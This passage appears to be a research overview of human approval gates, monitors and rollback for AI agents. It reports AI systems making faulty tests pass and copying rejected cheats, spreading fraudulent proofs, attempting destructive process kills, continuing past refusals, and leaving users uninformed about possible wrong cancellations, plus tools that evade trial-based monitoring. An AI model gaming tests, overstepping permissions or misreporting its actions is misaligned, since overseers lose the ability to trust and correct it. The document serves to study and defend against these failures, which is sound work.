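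Approval prompts cause some of the bypassing. Gusto adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. To remove the reason for doing so, Anthropic made auto mode interrupt people far less. Auto mode also ignores users' broadest allow rules, but those apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. The June figures predate the change of default, so they can't show whether fewer people now bypass the checks.

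In Yan's experiment, the simulated assistant carried out 148 overreaching actions among users who had written their own rules. The users had personally approved 133 of these, and the other 15 ran automatically under an allow rule. However, the simulated day had only 18 actions, which gave people little reason to look for ways to avoid the prompts, unlike a working day with hundreds of them.

In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), each approval prompt made the next one more likely to be approved, and reducing the number of prompts helped only if the remaining ones concerned the actions that mattered.

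### When waiting does the damage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo blames most of the gridlock on the dead signals, so the share that its cars caused is uncertain.

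Stopping is normally a safe fallback for a car, but at a busy junction it blocks everyone else, possibly including an ambulance. The requests had worked in smaller outages, but a large one puts the whole fleet in the same unfamiliar situation at once. Suppose a team can answer 40 queries a minute. It can handle 10 a minute without long waits, but if 60 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after an hour a new query has 1,200 ahead of it and waits half an hour. Any approval requirement for exploration is prone to such spikes, because whatever is new to one agent is usually new to all its copies.

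Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so they could proceed more decisively. This is sensible because one judgement about the outage can replace thousands of judgements about individual junctions.

A slow overseer can also lead to more exploration. In the model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent with a pending question should keep searching for the answer itself as long as one more search costs less than

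$$q\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right)$$

where $q$ is the chance that the search succeeds, $\eta$ is the cost of a human answer, $w$ is the cost of each minute's delay, and $1/a$ is the average wait in minutes. With $q$ at 0.2, $\eta$ at 2, $w$ at 1 and a ten-minute wait, a search is worth up to 2.4. If the wait grows to an hour, it is worth up to 12.4. An overloaded reviewer thus gives the agent a good reason to look further on its own, which is fine only if looking can't break anything.

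Making the agent itself more cautious has a similar drawback. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents 97 multi-stage analytical tasks. When a prerequisite had failed, the right choice was to stop. GPT-6 Astra correctly stopped in 23 percent of those cases, and in 79 percent when the instructions said that a justified stop counts as completing the task. But with those instructions, the share of cases in which it correctly continued when it should have fell from 82 to 67 percent.

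Whether that is an improvement depends on how common failed prerequisites are. If stopping is correct in 100 out of 1,000 decisions, the new instructions prevent 56 wrong continuations and cause 135 unnecessary stops. They then do more good than harm if a wrong continuation is more than 2.4 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, which is plausible for deleting a database but not for drafting a memo.

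### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar plan

An agent may have permission to read internal documents and send emails. If it reads a document containing passwords and then includes them in an email, two individually harmless steps add up to a leak. *SafetyDrift* (2026) calls this pattern safety drift and argues that a monitor that judges each step separately can't detect it.

A gate that triggers on novelty is hard to design because familiar commands can combine into unfamiliar sequences. The shop in the sales-report example let its agent run forty familiar commands without approval, and these can form more than 100 million different sequences of five. If the agent had already run 10,000 of those sequences, over 99.99 percent would still be new. Requiring approval for every new sequence would therefore stop nearly all of them, but a gate that checks only single commands would stop none.

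The practical answer is to require approval for particular combinations of actions. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 in which they could trace a successful attack to a specific action. A rule that distinguished only between reading and writing would have required approval for 18 of those actions. A rule that also tracked whether the agent had read any data covered all 29. After such a read, it required approval for every action that could send data outside, unless the destination was on an approved list. In 1,209 harmless runs, this raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904.

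All 11 additional catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The recordings involved a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result shows that a gate can cover a known dangerous combination with little downside, but only if somebody has thought of the combination first. *DreamGuard* (2026) is meant to avoid that requirement by using a trained model to score the risk accumulated over the whole run. It can hold an action that looks harmless by itself if the earlier steps were worrying.

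### What an agent learns by looking

Requiring approval can also deprive the overseer of evidence. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built around tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out and do harm only when the final call meets a hidden condition. One search tool was harmless unless the agent exported the latest results with cross-checking switched off.

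In one test, GPT-5.4 read the record of an agent's trials and decided whether to allow the final call. Half of the 170 cases were malicious. After one or two rounds of trials, the model allowed every call. After three, it blocked 56 percent of the malicious calls but also 29 percent of the harmless ones. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of call was 64 percent after three rounds and peaked at 81 percent after six. An agent that needed approval for every trial would have needed several approvals from a reviewer who did not yet have any basis for judging the requests.

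The benchmark is artificial, and the number of rounds may not be the whole explanation, because the third round of the standard procedure also adds a new kind of test, a sandbox trial. A better judge also needs less exploration. On the main set of cases, a detector trained for this purpose let through only 4.2 percent of malicious calls and blocked 5 percent of harmless ones after three rounds. These tools gain the agent's trust by behaving well while it tests them, so more trials don't automatically make the agent safer.

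*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to let agents explore. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva, and there may be one matching reservation or two. If the agent can read nothing that differs between the two cases, it will cancel without asking equally often in both, however capable it is. A warning in its instructions can make it cancel less often, but only by the same amount in both cases, so it gets no better at telling them apart.

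The researchers then tested 36 older agents with a search that showed one reservation and a count of two matches. The agents cancelled the reservation they saw in 54 percent of runs. Those that opened the second record rarely cancelled, while about three-quarters of the others did. Because the agents chose whether to look, careful agents may have been more likely both to open the record and to avoid cancelling. But raising the reasoning effort of a single model, gpt-oss-120b, also produced this pattern. It opened the second record in over 90 percent of runs, up from under 10 percent, and acted on an ambiguous request in under 5 percent, while still acting nearly always when only one record matched. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and never cancelled.

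These results support letting agents read without approval, as Claude Code mostly does, except for sensitive data that a later step could leak.

### Work that moves to someone else

A log of refusals records the blocked actions but not what the agent would have discovered by taking them. Some of those discoveries would have been like AlphaGo's move 37, which the MONA training method would have trained the agent not to play. Others might have prevented harm, for instance by exposing a security flaw before an attacker found it. Nobody has measured this loss, so any claim about whether it outweighs the accidents prevented is conjecture.

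Another worry is that approval slows careful developers down, and customers move to careless ones whose agents explore without it. This too is conjecture for whole companies, though individual users do switch off checks that annoy them. Suppose a careful and a careless developer each handle 500 tasks, with 2 harmful incidents per 100 tasks for the careful one and 4 for the careless one, or 30 in total. If an approval requirement halves the careful developer's rate, the total falls to 25. But each task that then moves to the careless developer adds 0.03 incidents, so the benefit is gone once 167 tasks have moved.

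When a developer starts requiring approval, some customers may switch to a rival. If the rival is no more dangerous than the developer was before the requirement, the switching can at most cancel the benefit of approval. Approval increases total harm through competition only if work moves to somebody considerably more dangerous. An extreme case would be an agent that built a successor without the agent's own safeguards.

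### Refused ideas that spread

A refusal stops one action, but an agent may still pursue the idea behind that action. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent stopped asking and carried on, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new method respected the refusals. When several agents share their work, an idea can also pass to agents that have never been refused anything.

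*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents were told to report a task they couldn't complete and not to write code to fit particular tests. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

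In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each cheat was then shown to a different agent in a shared record, nearly always labeled "rejected". Of these 172 agents, 59 (34 percent) also cheated. In a separate experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone.

When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid suggests that agents may take acceptance as permission, and that the record also shows them a method that works when every honest solution has failed. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

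Warnings from honest agents helped more than rejections if they came early. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent still cheated after a warning.

The effect seems to have depended on the agents' immediate situation. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, cheating spread to 30 percent within a few rounds, or to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

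Cheating has also spread among agents when no one had planted it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes fraudulent proofs that spread through a shared library of accepted work. In another case, agents exchanged tricks on a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the strength of the spread as unclear. The agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

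The reviewer in Vaid's experiment still stopped almost every cheat from being accepted, and if it had judged the 59 copies as reliably as the originals, it would probably have stopped all of those too. But $D$ in the formula grows when agents copy rejected cheats. Suppose six agents read each rejected cheat and a third of them copy it, so that every cheat leads to two more. After five rounds there have been 63 cheats, and a reviewer that misses 1 in 172 has a 31 percent chance of having approved at least one. Going by Vaid's other results, an approved cheat would then spread much faster. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might prevent this, but nobody has tested it.

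### Where approval removes risk

Approval is most likely to reduce total harm when an action is irreversible and the approval system can detect it. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic says Claude then found a safer way or checked with the user, so it doesn't appear to have caused the same damage another way.

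A few dangerous actions can cause most of the damage. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 dangerous actions do 1 unit of damage each and the other 50 do 1,000 units each. If reviewers saw every action and caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones, about 44,000 of the 50,950 units would remain. If they saw only the 50 worst actions and caught 60 percent of them, about 21,000 units would remain, even though the other 950 ran unchecked. The 60 percent is a guess, but it is within the range that attentive volunteers achieved.

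*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends that developers decide where to require human approval based on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, since people can't approve every action in a long chain. It would also let developers relax approval for agents that have proved reliable. This needs care, because a thousand safe file edits are little evidence of how an agent will handle its first deletion.

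The overseer also has to know something the agent doesn't, as the database administrator does about "resync". If the agent remembers why the administrator refused and checks what similar commands restore, it makes fewer dangerous attempts later, and $D$ shrinks instead of growing.

Some evidence suggests that telling agents why an action was denied helps. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared agents that received a bare denial with agents that were also told which requirement they had missed. With the explanation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 across all the models tested. Agents met the requirement and got the action approved after 9.1 percent of denials, up from 5.5 percent. The share of tasks completed rose only from 68.9 to 70.9 percent, which could be chance. Explanations seem to stop agents from repeating requests that won't be approved, but they don't often turn a denial into a success.

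### Undoing a trial instead of approving it

If someone can undo a trial, nobody has to predict its result, and the agent may still keep what it learned. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent that has gone wrong can return to an earlier state with a note on what failed. This preserves much of the benefit of exploration without requiring a reviewer to read a hundred approval prompts.

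But few actions are fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person responsible can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A deleted message fails the last condition if somebody has read it. In their draft ratings of 536 tools for agents, 62 percent only read data. Of the other 203, 31 met the standard for exact restoration and 115 were in the most severe class. The ratings are rough, because a reviewer from the same team agreed with only half of a sample and usually chose a more severe class for the rest.

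Restoring the old state can itself do damage. In one experiment, the agent edited a file, a colleague then added a paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work. In another, dropping a table the agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had before, but deleted a row somebody had added later. The recovery command "resync" is dangerous for the same reason.

The option to undo can also make agents less careful. Zhao and colleagues told 13 older agents that they could reverse an action and gave them a tool to do so. Agents that had held back now acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted when a second record might match, 11 told the user about that record in at most half of those cases. The risk then moves from the action to the agent's report of it, because a user who doesn't know that the agent may have cancelled the wrong flight has no reason to restore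 it.

If nobody approves an agent's requests beforehand, somebody has to check the results afterwards. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop supervising each step, the work of verification moves to the surrounding software and to whoever must repair mistakes. Of the 63 public papers and documents on agents they examined, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent did, but only 2 clearly showed a means of recovery. The sample covers only published material, so developers may have recovery tools that it doesn't describe. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a similar gap, with some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works.

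It makes sense to rely on rollback for actions that can be undone and reserve approval for those that can't. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the state before any destructive action on the system's own machines, and requiring human approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world, such as sending emails. *MemTX* (2026) checks only irreversible tools, for example blocking a refund until the agent has determined whether the customer is entitled to one. *POLAR* (2026) plans a sequence of recovery steps before an action runs, so that a reviewer can inspect them before approving the action. Similarly, the shop in the sales-report example could drop its limit of five test runs on a copy and still require approval for runs on the real table.
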